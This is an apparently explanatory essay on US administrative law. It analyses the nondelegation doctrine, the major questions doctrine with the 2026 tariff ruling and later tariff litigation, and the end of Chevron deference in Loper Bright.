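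The justices disagreed about whether the agency had shown restraint. Gorsuch compared spending of $2.29 billion in 1998 with $8.59 billion in 2024, nearly double after inflation. Kagan started from 1999, when the new programs were fully running, and found that charges to carriers had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. Her starting point seems better. Still, steady spending is weak evidence that the statute would have stopped commissioners from expanding the programs, since successive commissioners might simply have chosen to keep them modest. The contribution factor rose from under 4 percent to nearly 37 percent, partly because carriers' revenue from phone service shrank.

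Kagan's majority opinion declined to rule on two other provisions because nobody had challenged them specifically. These provisions let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers, and the agency has not held these services to the same criteria. In 2024 it announced that it would use the provisions to pay for Wi-Fi hotspots that students and library patrons could take home. Gorsuch suspected that the majority could not defend the provisions, and someone could still challenge them in a later case.

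### Who may advise the agency

The FCC gets the figures from the Universal Service Administrative Company, a private nonprofit that belongs to an association of carriers. The company manages the fund, estimates its expenses and adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts. Consumers' Research argued that the FCC had handed government power to a private body, in breach of the private nondelegation doctrine.

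The Court had two precedents involving coal. In 1936 it struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a replacement law, under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

The Court upheld the universal-service arrangement because the FCC keeps the final say. The company that administers it may not make policy and must ask the FCC when the rules are unclear or don't cover a situation. Anyone who objects to one of the company's decisions can have the FCC decide the question afresh. The company's projections have no legal effect until the FCC approves them.

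Consumers' Research objected that the FCC merely rubber-stamps the projections. The Supreme Court answered that how often the FCC changes them doesn't matter and would be hard to interpret anyway. An agency that seldom changes a projection may be inattentive, or it may have discussed the draft informally beforehand, or the job may be so narrow that there is little to dispute. These explanations are reasonable, but the resulting test concerns who has the legal power to decide, not how carefully they use it, so an agency that approved every recommendation after a glance would apparently pass.

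The justices also rejected the appeals court's view that the two delegations together, from Congress to the FCC and from the FCC to the company, might violate the Constitution even if neither did alone. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that the Constitution contains any distinct rule against private delegation.

### The case for a stricter test

Gorsuch made the fullest argument for reviving the doctrine six years earlier, in the case of Herman Gundy. Gundy pleaded guilty to a sexual offense in 2005, the year before Congress passed a national law on the registration of sex offenders. Congress wrote more than 20 pages of rules for people convicted after the law passed, but gave the Attorney General authority to "specify the applicability" of those rules to the half million or so people convicted before it. Gundy did not register after he left prison, and a court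 convicted him for it.

In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld the federal sex offender registration law without a majority opinion. Justice Kagan and three colleagues read the law as requiring the Attorney General to register all offenders convicted before its enactment as soon as feasible, which left only practical questions of timing and method. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the Court's test for delegations in a suitable case. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, and Justice Kavanaugh took no part.

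In the dissent, Gorsuch defines legislative power as the power to make general rules for the conduct of private people. Drawing on John Locke, he argues that the people gave this power to Congress and that Congress has no right to pass it on. The framers also made lawmaking difficult on purpose. A bill must pass two chambers with different electorates, and then get either the President's approval or enough votes to override a veto. This forces legislators to deliberate, gives minorities a chance to block laws aimed at them, and keeps laws few and fairly stable.

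An official who can write the rules alone avoids all of this. In Gorsuch's account, for six months one Attorney General did not require the earlier offenders to register, the Justice Department then required all of them to, and later Attorneys General told the states to register only some. Kagan's opinion describes a steadier policy, under which all of them have had to register since 2007. Sex offenders are about as unpopular as any group in the country, and Gorsuch asks what would protect the next group if a prosecutor can write the criminal rules for this one.

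Gorsuch also complains that members of Congress, who could not agree on what to do about past offenders, took credit for a "comprehensive" law and avoided blame by leaving the hard decision to the Attorney General. This turns the blame-avoidance theory of delegation into a constitutional argument. The theory also explains why he won't trust Congress to guard its own powers, since its members often gain by giving them away.

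Gorsuch would allow three kinds of delegation. Congress may decide the policy and let others fill in details, as it did when it had the tax commissioner design stamps for margarine packages. It may make a rule depend on a fact that an official has to find, as when it made the Brooklyn Bridge lawful if the Secretary of War found that it would not obstruct shipping on the East River. And it may give the President wide discretion in areas where he already has constitutional powers, such as foreign affairs. Gorsuch argues that "intelligible principle" was originally just a summary of these rules, and that lawyers began to treat it as a looser test in the late 1940s.

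Some of the provisions described earlier would survive this test. Congress set the coke-oven limits itself. The emission standard based on the best-performing 12 percent of plants depends largely on facts, although dividing an industry into subcategories is hard to call a detail. The Secretary's power to issue the protections he "deems necessary and advisable" for threatened species looks more vulnerable, because Congress never decided how much protection those species should get.

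Yet Gorsuch also thinks Congress left only details to the Secretary of Agriculture in an old law that let the Secretary regulate the "use and occupancy" of public forests to protect them from destruction. That law gave the Secretary a great deal to decide. If those decisions were only details, the rules for a threatened owl might be too. Gorsuch admits that the line can be hard to see, and his test could be strict or lenient depending on who applies it.

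Gorsuch's 2025 dissent is narrower. He argued that the universal-service law fails even the existing test, because taxation is among the government's greatest powers and so calls for strict guidance. He found no case in which the Court had let an agency tax people domestically without a rate set by Congress, apart from some property taxes with a fixed total. He also attacked the habit of citing phrases the Court has upheld before. "Just and reasonable" has a fairly definite meaning for a monopoly utility's prices because judges worked it out over a long period, but it would have almost none if Congress told the Secretary of Education to set a "just and reasonable" tax on university endowments.

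This seems right, and it makes the list of approved phrases less reassuring than it looks.

Kagan's main reply, in the Supreme Court in 2019, was that if the delegation in Gundy's case were invalid, "then most of Government is unconstitutional", because Congress has to rely on officials' discretion to carry out its programs. The finding that more than 99 percent of significant laws delegate some authority supports her claim, but it doesn't show how many would fail Gorsuch's test, since many may leave officials only details or facts to settle.

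Gorsuch answers that Congress could still adopt any policy under his rule. It could delegate details and fact-finding, and could ask agencies to recommend the wording of new laws. But the change would be harder than this suggests. Nearly all the congressional drafters Gluck and Bressman interviewed recognized the need for consensus as a reason for unclear laws, so some laws would probably never pass if Congress had to settle every policy question in them. Gorsuch would accept that as a consequence of a system designed to make lawmaking hard, while Kagan thinks his rule would leave Congress unable to do its job.

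After 2019 the Court seemed to have enough votes to change the test, since four justices were open to doing so and Kavanaugh had not yet voted. But in 2025 Roberts and Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion, which kept the test. Kavanaugh explained that other rulings had already eased much of the concern about broad delegations. Courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, and under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. He also suggested that the test has lasted because nobody can agree on a workable replacement, or because a stricter one might weaken the President's power to carry out the laws.

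Kavanaugh would apply the doctrine even more lightly to national security and foreign policy. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with Gorsuch that broad delegations in those fields and in emergencies invite abuse, but rejects his remedy. Gorsuch wrote about delegated power again in a 2026 concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### What the founders did

Gorsuch's argument depends on the claim that the founding generation recognized a real limit on delegation. The law professors Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley deny this, arguing that the founders saw nothing wrong with a legislature authorizing others to make rules, as long as it could take the power back. Ilan Wurman, another law professor, replies that the founders did recognize a limit, even if they disagreed about where it lay.

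Much of the evidence comes from the statutes of the first Congresses. In *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh listed several that granted broad discretion, and Gorsuch tried to explain why they don't count against his position.

| Early law | What Congress left open | Gorsuch's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Military pensions, 1789 | The regulations for paying them | Not a traditionally legislative matter |
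| Patents, 1790 | Whether an invention was "sufficiently useful and important" | Not a traditionally legislative matter |
| Trade with Indian tribes, 1790 | The rules that licensed traders had to follow | None given |
| Embargoes, 1794 | Whether public safety required one | Presidents have their own powers in foreign affairs |
| Property tax, 1798 | Changes to assessments, as "just and equitable" | Congress fixed the total at $2 million and each state's share |

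The trading law fits poorly with Gorsuch's theory, because private traders had to obey whatever rules the President prescribed. Gorsuch might classify relations with the tribes as foreign affairs, which would make the law consistent with his theory but stretch the foreign affairs exception.

The property tax is an even harder case, and the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo has made it central to the argument against a strict founding-era rule. Gorsuch is right that a tax with a fixed total is not a precedent for a tax without one. But landowners cared about their own bills, and when commissioners raised the valuation of one farm, its owner paid a larger share of the state's fixed amount. The commissioners had only the words "just and equitable" to guide them in making that change.

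Wurman's side can also point to a 1791 House debate over whether to let the President choose the routes of post roads. Opponents objected that this would give away legislative power, and Congress ended up naming the routes town by town. Skeptics can answer that politicians often call a proposal unconstitutional when they merely dislike it, and that the resulting 1792 law still let the Postmaster General choose among some roads.

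The record makes it unlikely that the founding era had a rule as strict as Gorsuch's, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. It is also weak evidence about modern agencies because, as Kavanaugh concedes, the early federal government regulated private conduct much less than today's does.

### How much discretion the test removes

The next serious attempt to revive the doctrine concerned refrigerants. In 2020 Congress ordered an 85 percent cut by 2036 in hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and had EPA divide a shrinking supply of allowances among companies. One of those companies, Choice Refrigerants, argued that Congress had not told EPA how to allocate 98 percent of the allowances, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Asked to Settle Refrigerants Regulation Dispute* (2026). The company told the Supreme Court that EPA had "zero guidance" for reordering a multibillion-dollar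 market (Choice Refrigerants, 2026).

Congress had specified the exact size of the cut but, according to the company, had left open who would bear it. EPA could favor firms with large past sales or set allowances aside for newcomers, and a company's survival might depend on the choice.

In August 2025, an appeals court upheld EPA's method for 2024 through 2028 (Climate Litigation Database, *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*). Twenty-one states urged the Supreme Court to take the case (Kurt, 2026, *21 States, Other Prominent Parties, File SCOTUS Briefs in 'Choice Refrigerants' Case*). On June 22, 2026, the Court declined to hear it without explanation (Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). It does not appear to have agreed to hear another nondelegation case since.

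A refusal like this sets no precedent. But four justices are enough to accept a case, and three had dissented in 2025, so either the dissenters could not find a fourth vote or they did not want this case.

The test therefore removes very little discretion directly. Congress can let an agency choose between very different policies as long as it states an aim and some limit that a court can enforce. The doctrine has more effect when judges interpret a statute narrowly to uphold it. The Attorney General lost the power to exempt past offenders indefinitely this way, and the FCC lost the power to fund basic services that most households don't yet have. Each such ruling narrows only one statute and removes only the most extreme uses of the agency's authority. The FCC can still decide whether to raise a poor household's monthly phone discount, which is usually $9.25.

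## Which decisions need clearer authority from Congress?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a rule that would transform an industry, though general wording in a statute can support an ordinary rule. The Supreme Court used this reasoning to stop several Biden administration programs between 2021 and 2023. On February 20, 2026, it ruled 6–3 against President Trump's emergency tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

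A ruling against an agency under the major questions doctrine leaves the statute in force, whereas a violation of the nondelegation doctrine makes the delegation void. Under the major questions doctrine, judges hold only that Congress has not given the agency the particular power it claims. The agency can still rely on the same statutory language for other purposes, and Congress can grant the missing power by passing a clearer law.

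### What makes a question major

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts went back over earlier disputes in which the government had claimed a sweeping power on uncertain wording. The government lost all five of these:

| Case | Words in the statute | Power the government claimed | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | "Drugs", meaning articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" | To regulate tobacco products | The tobacco industry and its customers |
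| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | To halt evictions during Covid-19 | Nearly $50 billion |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | To impose a vaccine mandate | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "Best system of emission reduction" | To move the country's power plants away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
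| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "Waive or modify" student loan provisions | To cancel student debt | $430 billion |

The government's reading often fit the ordinary meaning of the words. Nicotine affects how the body works, so cigarettes fit the definition of a drug. An eviction ban can slow an epidemic, and closing coal plants reduces emissions. Roberts accepted that the words in such cases could support the government's reading "as a matter of definitional possibilities". The Court still rejected that reading, partly because the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress and partly because the justices doubted that Congress would delegate so much power in such general language.

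Some evidence supports that doubt. Most of the congressional drafters Gluck and Bressman interviewed expected agencies to settle questions within their expertise but not major policy questions. However, a question can be both. For example, whether to phase out coal is a major policy question that takes a good deal of expertise about power plants to answer well.

A large sum alone doesn't make a question major, since many routine pollution rules also cost billions. Judges also look at the statute's history. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes the Court's earlier warning about agencies that find "an unheralded power" in a "long-extant statute". Judges also consider whether the job suits the official. For example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ordered the eviction ban, although its experts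 specialize in infectious disease rather than housing.

There is no formula for how clear the authorization has to be. When Congress has let Presidents impose tariffs, it has used words such as "duty" and added limits, and the majority in 2026 used that practice as a guide. But in 1976 the Court accepted less exact wording, holding that a law letting the President "adjust" imports that threatened national security allowed license fees on imported oil. In 2026 the justices explained that this law also mentioned duties nearby and let the President take such action "as he deems necessary." Congress used almost the same phrase in the provision on threatened species. So open-ended wording can apparently count as clear authority if Congress has plainly addressed the subject.

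Congress can satisfy the major questions doctrine without leaving officials less discretion. A law that let the President set any tariff he liked would be clear, though someone would surely challenge it under the nondelegation doctrine. Most decisions need no special clarity. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which lost the vaccine case, can still rely on the statutory phrase "safe and healthful working conditions" when it requires guards on saws.

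### Why "regulate" did not include tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 gives the President economic tools against foreign threats. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The President may then take the actions that the Act lists in nine verbs, including to "regulate ... importation".

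Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits. He imposed duties of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico, 10 percent on most goods from China, and later at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. In April 2025 he raised one of the duties on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent, and the next day to 125 percent. The drug-related duty brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 percent.

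Small businesses and 12 states sued. Six justices agreed with them that a tariff is a tax and that the power to "regulate" does not include the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, may regulate securities trading, but the government admitted that the agency may not tax it. The government could not point to any other statute in which "regulate" included taxing. The same sentence of IEEPA also applies "regulate" to exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional. None of the other eight verbs in the provision lets the President raise revenue.

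The Court considered tariffs different in kind from import bans because tariffs take money from domestic importers for the Treasury. The government had argued that a President who may ban imports may also do something milder. An importer might well prefer a 10 percent duty to a ban, but the Court's distinction seems sound because the power to tax imports at will, unlike the power to block them, gives a President revenue that Congress did not vote for.

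The government had a better argument from history. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on many imports, and his lawyers later defended it under IEEPA's predecessor, which contained the same words. A specialized appeals court accepted that defense in 1975, and two years later Congress reused the words in IEEPA. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the main dissent, concluded that people at the time would have understood the new law to cover tariffs. The majority answered that one limited lower-court ruling had not settled what the words meant. Nixon had relied on other statutes when he announced the surcharge, and his lawyers turned to the predecessor law only after importers sued.

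All six justices in the majority joined the reasoning so far, which is ordinary statutory interpretation. Roberts added a major questions argument that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Congress had always delegated tariff powers explicitly and with strict limits, such as a maximum rate, an expiry date or a required investigation. Under the government's reading of IEEPA, the President needed only to declare an emergency to impose tariffs, and the government said no court could review that declaration. Congress could end the emergency only by passing a law, which the President could veto.

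No President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century, and the stakes were far larger than in earlier cases. The government cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, more than nine times the student debt at issue in 2023. It also valued the trade agreements that depended on the tariffs at up to $15 trillion. When the government argues that a policy is important, it may therefore help to show that the policy needs clearer authority.

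Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because the ordinary tools of interpretation "amply support" the result, according to the Congressional Research Service. She relied on the meaning of "regulate", the other verbs on the list and the limits in other tariff laws. Jackson wrote separately that the committee reports on IEEPA and its predecessor show that Congress meant to let Presidents freeze and control foreign property.

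### Where the doctrine comes from

The justices who accept the doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch regards it as a rule that protects the Constitution's grant of lawmaking power to Congress, and he traces it to older rules about delegated power. One example is a 1786 English case about a company of cutlers. Parliament had given the company broad authority over its members, and the company made a bylaw that let its officers search workshops for bad work. When the officers seized some forks, the court held the seizure unlawful because Parliament had not "expressly given" the company such an extraordinary power.

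Gorsuch found similar rulings about an Alabama town that charged $1,000 for a liquor license and about agents who borrowed money in their employers' names. These cases show that judges have long read some grants of power strictly, but a cutlers' company is very different from a federal agency. His railroad commission cases, from the decades around 1900, are more comparable, and in them courts refused to find large powers in vague statutes.

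Barrett thinks the doctrine is simply part of reading a text sensibly. In 2023 she gave the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. If the babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel, most people would think she went too far, even though the children had fun. Gorsuch replied that people think so only because they already believe a babysitter needs express permission for something so unusual. The trip might be fine if one parent gave the other the same instruction.

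This disagreement could decide a close case. Under Gorsuch's version, a judge must reject an agency's claim to an extraordinary power unless the authorization is clear, even if the agency has the more natural reading. Barrett would have the judge always adopt the most natural reading, with the size of the power considered only as part of the context. Ronald Levin, a law professor, argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review) that Barrett's support for the doctrine has become "nominal at best".

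Gorsuch also accused Kagan of applying the doctrine without admitting it. She had dissented when the Court stopped the vaccine mandate, the coal rule and the student debt plan, arguing that broad words should have broad effect. In the tariff case she pointed out that the President was claiming an unparalleled power that no predecessor had found in the law. A judge applying the doctrine would consider much the same thing. Levin calls the accusation odd, because judges regularly read one broad statute more generously than another when the contexts differ. He adds that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests the case would have come out differently without the doctrine.

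Levin is probably right about Roberts, but Gorsuch's reasoning is less clear. He joined the part of the opinion that found that "regulate" does not include the power to tax. Yet in his own opinion he wrote that tariffs "fix rules that control, adjust, or govern imports", which is close to the dictionary definition of regulating them. If he meant that, the doctrine may have decided his vote.

### Foreign affairs

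Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, accepted the major questions doctrine and agreed that the tariffs were a major question, but he thought IEEPA authorized them clearly enough. He cited Nixon's 1971 surcharge and argued that tariffs suit the President's role, which Gorsuch conceded. Gorsuch answered that a single surcharge, which the Supreme Court never reviewed, was weak evidence of a tradition.

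Kavanaugh also argued that judges should not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, where Congress has often given Presidents wide latitude. Roberts replied that Presidents have some foreign affairs powers of their own, but that peacetime tariffs are not among them, as the government had conceded. He also refused to make an exception for emergency laws, because emergencies are easy to declare and slow to end. The first IEEPA emergency, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force after more than four decades.

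The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) advises that foreign affairs is now "not a safe harbor" from the major questions doctrine. This goes too far, since only three justices, including Roberts, supported that part of his opinion. Three dissented from it, and the other three did not need to decide the issue. Roberts also left open how the doctrine applies to foreign affairs powers other than tariffs. A President who relied on general statutory language to block foreign investment, for example, could still argue for an exception.

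Thomas also wrote his own dissent. According to Gorsuch, Thomas would let Congress hand most of its powers, including the power over tariffs, to the President without limit. A year earlier, Thomas had joined Gorsuch in arguing that Congress had given the FCC too little guidance on charges to telephone companies, so he evidently thinks tariffs are different.

### Tariffs under other laws

Trump signed a proclamation the same day replacing the tariffs with a 10 percent surcharge on virtually all imports from February 24 to July 24, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). He relied on Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days to deal with balance-of-payments deficits (broadly, when a country pays out more abroad than it takes in). No President had used Section 122 before, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

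In May a divided panel of the Court of International Trade, which hears tariff cases, held that this surcharge was unlawful too. But the judges gave relief to only three importers, and everyone else had to keep paying (Allen, Dvoretzky and colleagues, *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs*, 2026). On June 11 an appeals court suspended that relief until it decides the government's appeal. It thought the trade court's reading of Section 122 "may be incorrect", according to the Metals Service Center Institute, a trade association. Two businesses have urged the appeals court to uphold the ruling, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*.

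The administration used the 150 days to prepare tariffs under Section 301 of the same Act. That section lets the U.S. Trade Representative act against unfair foreign practices, but only after an investigation and consultations with the country concerned. By May, four investigations covered more than 70 countries, which supply 99 percent of American imports, according to JURIST's *US court invalidates Trump's 10 percent global tariff for three plaintiffs* (2026). One concerned whether 60 countries were doing enough to ban goods made with forced labor.

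New tariffs on 60 trading partners followed in July. Small businesses sued again, arguing that Trump was trying to bring back duties the Supreme Court had rejected (South China Morning Post, *US small businesses sue Trump administration over new 'forced labour' tariffs*, 2026). By a trade court hearing around the end of September, the challengers included 25 Democratic-led states (Knauth, *US trade court probes Trump's 'forced labor' tariffs*, 2026). A coalition of small businesses has also told the court that the report behind the tariffs does not meet the statute's requirements (Law360, *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*).

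These challengers may have a harder case than the ones who sued under IEEPA, because Congress mentions "duties" in Section 301. When Roberts listed the limits in tariff laws, he cited Section 301 for its procedures, not for a maximum rate. An appeals court has also upheld earlier Section 301 tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Chinese goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 301 Tariffs on Imports from China Upheld Again* recounts that the trade court in that case found the Trade Representative had not properly answered thousands of public comments. The trade court let the office supply the missing reasons, and the appeals court accepted them.

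The February ruling did not remove IEEPA from trade policy. The justices declined to define everything that "regulate ... importation" covers. The trade court has since held that IEEPA let Trump end the duty-free treatment of low-value packages, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*. Ending an exemption differs from imposing a new tariff because Congress had already set the duty or authorized it in another statute, though an importer of cheap goods may not see much difference.

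The President could still tax most of the country's imports, but he lost speed and freedom from limits, mainly. Under IEEPA, as he read it, he could more than triple a rate in two days and keep it there indefinitely. Section 122 limits the rate and the duration, and Section 301 requires months of work that opponents can challenge in court.

The government must also pay back what it collected. Arnold & Porter put the total at about $170 billion on the day of the ruling, and Levin later put it at more than $200 billion. The trade court ordered refunds for every importer who had paid. The government has argued on appeal that Supreme Court precedent bars such broad relief, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*.

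### Objections to the doctrine

Critics complain that nobody can tell in advance which questions are major. The sums in the Court's cases range from billions of dollars to trillions, and many rules that no judge has called extraordinary also involve billions, as the coal rule did. Novelty is just as hard to measure. Suppose OSHA has long required ventilation to clear dust from factories and now requires it to clear viruses from offices. An opponent could call this a new power over public health, while OSHA could call it the same power applied to a different hazard.

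Gorsuch would answer that courts apply many similar rules, such as requiring Congress to be clear before a law applies to past conduct. But a judge can usually tell whether a law applies to the past, while deciding whether a power is "extraordinary" takes much more judgment.

An unclear threshold also leaves judges room to follow their own preferences, and the votes give some reason to worry that they do. Kagan and Sotomayor would have upheld the last four programs in the table, all from the Obama or Biden administration, and Jackson, who joined the Court in 2022, would have upheld the student debt plan. Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh voted against all four. These six justices switched sides in the tariff case, so each found broader power for a President of the party that had put them on the Court. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett ruled against Presidents of both parties. Five cases are too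 few to prove bias, and the statutes differed, but the doctrine has not led justices with different politics to the same answers.

Another objection is that the doctrine favors inaction. In her 2022 dissent in the coal case, Kagan accused the majority of an "anti-administrative-state stance" and argued that Congress often writes broadly because its members can't foresee new problems and know that they lack expertise. If judges distrust new uses of old statutes, agencies will have the most trouble acting on the problems Congress didn't foresee. The doctrine will seldom stop an agency from repealing a rule, because the agency usually claims no new power when it does so.

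Gorsuch calls the major questions doctrine "pro-Congress." He argues that if judges wrongly find a power in a statute, the President will probably veto any bill to take it back, whereas if they wrongly deny a power, Congress can grant it by an ordinary majority with the President's support.

This is a good argument, and the tariffs illustrate it well, since no President would want to give up the power to tax any import. But it depends on Congress being able to pass clear laws when it wants to, and the need for consensus often prevents this. If a court wrongly denies an agency a power, the agency may therefore go without it for decades, even if a majority in Congress would like to grant it. The tariff ruling does weaken the charge that the doctrine works only against regulation of business, because Roberts used it to protect importers from a Republican President.

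### How much discretion the doctrine removes

The seven earlier major questions cases that Roberts cited, going back to 2000, concern very large decisions. They don't cover a rule of ordinary size, even if the statutory wording is just as vague. EPA can still divide an industry into subcategories, the FCC can still choose how large a discount poor households get on their phone bills, and the Secretary of the Interior can still decide which protections a threatened owl receives.

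Counting court cases understates the reach of the major questions doctrine, because some agencies must have dropped ambitious rules that they expected to lose in court. But those agencies can often adopt a narrower rule under the same statutory language. After West Virginia v. EPA, the agency could not use the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to force a nationwide move away from coal, but it could still decide how cleanly a coal plant has to run.

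## What did the end of Chevron deference take from agencies, and what did it leave?

The major questions doctrine covers only extraordinary claims of power. In ordinary cases, agencies could rely on Chevron deference until the U.S. Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright* on June 28, 2024. Agencies can no longer choose among the possible meanings of an unclear word, but they keep whatever discretion Congress has given them. The extent of that discretion depends on how readily judges find that a statute grants it, and appeals courts disagree about what wording a statute needs to do so.

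### Chevron's two steps

The rule takes its name from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute over the meaning of "stationary source". Congress had told states to require permits for new or modified stationary sources of air pollution. Under President Reagan, EPA let states count an entire plant as one source, as though it stood under a bubble. Suppose a factory adds a boiler that emits 50 tons a year and closes a furnace that emitted 60. The boiler needs a permit if each device counts as a source, but not if the whole plant does, because the plant's total emissions have fallen.

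At the first step, a judge used the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, the agency had to follow Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept, at the second step, any permissible reading the agency offered, even one the judge would not have chosen. In 1984 the Supreme Court decided that Congress had not settled how to count sources and upheld the bubble.

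The justices reasoned that EPA understood a complex program better than judges did, and that it answered to an elected President. In later cases they relied on a presumption that Congress wants an agency to resolve ambiguities in the laws it administers. An agency could also change its interpretation, as EPA had done with "stationary source". From 2005 it could replace a court's earlier reading with its own, unless that court had called the statute unambiguous.

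Over time, the Court limited Chevron deference mainly to readings that agencies adopted through public rulemaking or formal decisions in individual cases, and it excluded major questions. The justices last deferred under Chevron in 2016, but lower courts relied on it until it ended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024).

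### Why the Court overruled it

The case that ended Chevron deference concerned who pays for observers on Atlantic herring boats. The National Marine Fisheries Service wanted observers on half the trips that certain boats made. If it did not supply one at public expense, the owner had to hire one for up to $710 a day, which the Service thought could reduce the owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent. Congress had allowed the Service to require observers and had made three other groups of boats pay for them, but it had not specified who should pay on herring boats. Two appeals courts upheld the rule, one of them after finding the law ambiguous on this point and deferring to the Service. The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether to keep Chevron. Six justices voted to overrule it, and the Court sent the cases back without deciding whether the owners had to pay.

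Chief Justice Roberts based his opinion on the APA, which sets deferential tests for reviewing an agency's policy choices and factfinding but none for questions of law. The APA also requires courts to interpret both statutes and the Constitution, and Roberts reasoned that courts should not defer to agencies about statutes because they do not defer to them about the Constitution.

Justice Kagan answered in dissent that Congress had set no standard for reviewing questions of law, although it expressly called for review from scratch elsewhere in the same section. A judge who asks whether an agency's reading is reasonable has still decided a legal question. Roberts conceded that the text contains no standard, but replied that Congress didn't need to include one because judges had always decided legal questions for themselves. The history is more mixed, since the Court accepted agencies' conclusions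 about the coal-burning railroad and the newsboys in the 1940s and continued to defer in some cases after the APA passed. Kagan's more modest claim, that the APA neither requires nor forbids deference, fits this record better.

Roberts also argued that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it. Judges look for that meaning in disputes between private parties, and he saw no reason for them to accept any other reading when an agency is involved: "if it is not the best, it is not permissible."

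Kagan replied with examples from earlier cases. The Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide whether Washington State's gray squirrels were a "distinct" population, since they live apart from others of their species but differ little from them genetically. Two other agencies had to provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon, which meant deciding how many aircraft could fly over it, where and when. Kagan argued that Congress had not answered either question. In her view, biologists and aviation officials know more than judges about such things, and they work for a President who has to defend the trade-offs to voters.

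Roberts called the presumption behind Chevron a fiction, because many or perhaps most statutory ambiguities are unintentional. Kagan answered that Congress knows it will leave some ambiguities by accident, and that she knew of only two statutes in forty years that had told courts not to defer. The interviews with congressional drafters mostly support her. The drafters' main exception was for major policy questions, and Chevron had already stopped applying to the largest of those.

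Roberts's practical complaint is harder to answer. Judges never agreed on how unclear a statute had to be before they deferred, so one judge might see ambiguity everywhere and another might almost never see it. But the new rule has a similar weakness, since judges now have to agree on how clearly Congress must grant discretion.

### The weight of an agency's opinion

Judges may still consider an agency's view of a statute. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the weight they give it depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is, which lawyers call Skidmore respect. In *Loper Bright* the Court added that a view may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time the law passed and has kept to it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

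Agencies therefore have a reason not to change their legal positions. For example, if the Fish and Wildlife Service has to defend its new legal argument against the blanket rule, an opponent could point out that the Service used that rule for decades.

*Skidmore* respect never requires a judge to accept the agency's view, and may not require the judge to consider it. In an immigration case in December 2024, a majority of a Sixth Circuit panel interpreted a statute without citing *Skidmore*, and wrote that the Supreme Court's remarks about agency views were not a mandate. The third judge thought the panel should have discussed an agency ruling that had stood since 2001. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, conclude from the Supreme Court's next term that respect for an agency's view now depends on how early the agency adopted it and how consistently the agency has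 held it. Mulvey was a lawyer for the herring companies, and this version of *Skidmore* would help their side in future cases because it leaves out the agency's expertise.

### Rulings from the Chevron years

Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in Loper Bright did not reopen the thousands of cases in which judges had deferred to agencies under Chevron. Their holdings that particular agency actions are lawful remain binding, including Chevron's own holding on the EPA's "bubble" rule. A court needs a better reason to overturn such a holding than its reliance on Chevron.

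It is less clear whether those holdings also fix what the statutes mean. Eli Nachmany argues in *Deference Undisturbed* that they do not, according to an abstract posted by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that opposes deference to agencies. In his view, a court that deferred under Chevron decided only that a regulation was valid. An agency may therefore drop the regulation, but it cannot rely on the old ruling to reinstate it later.

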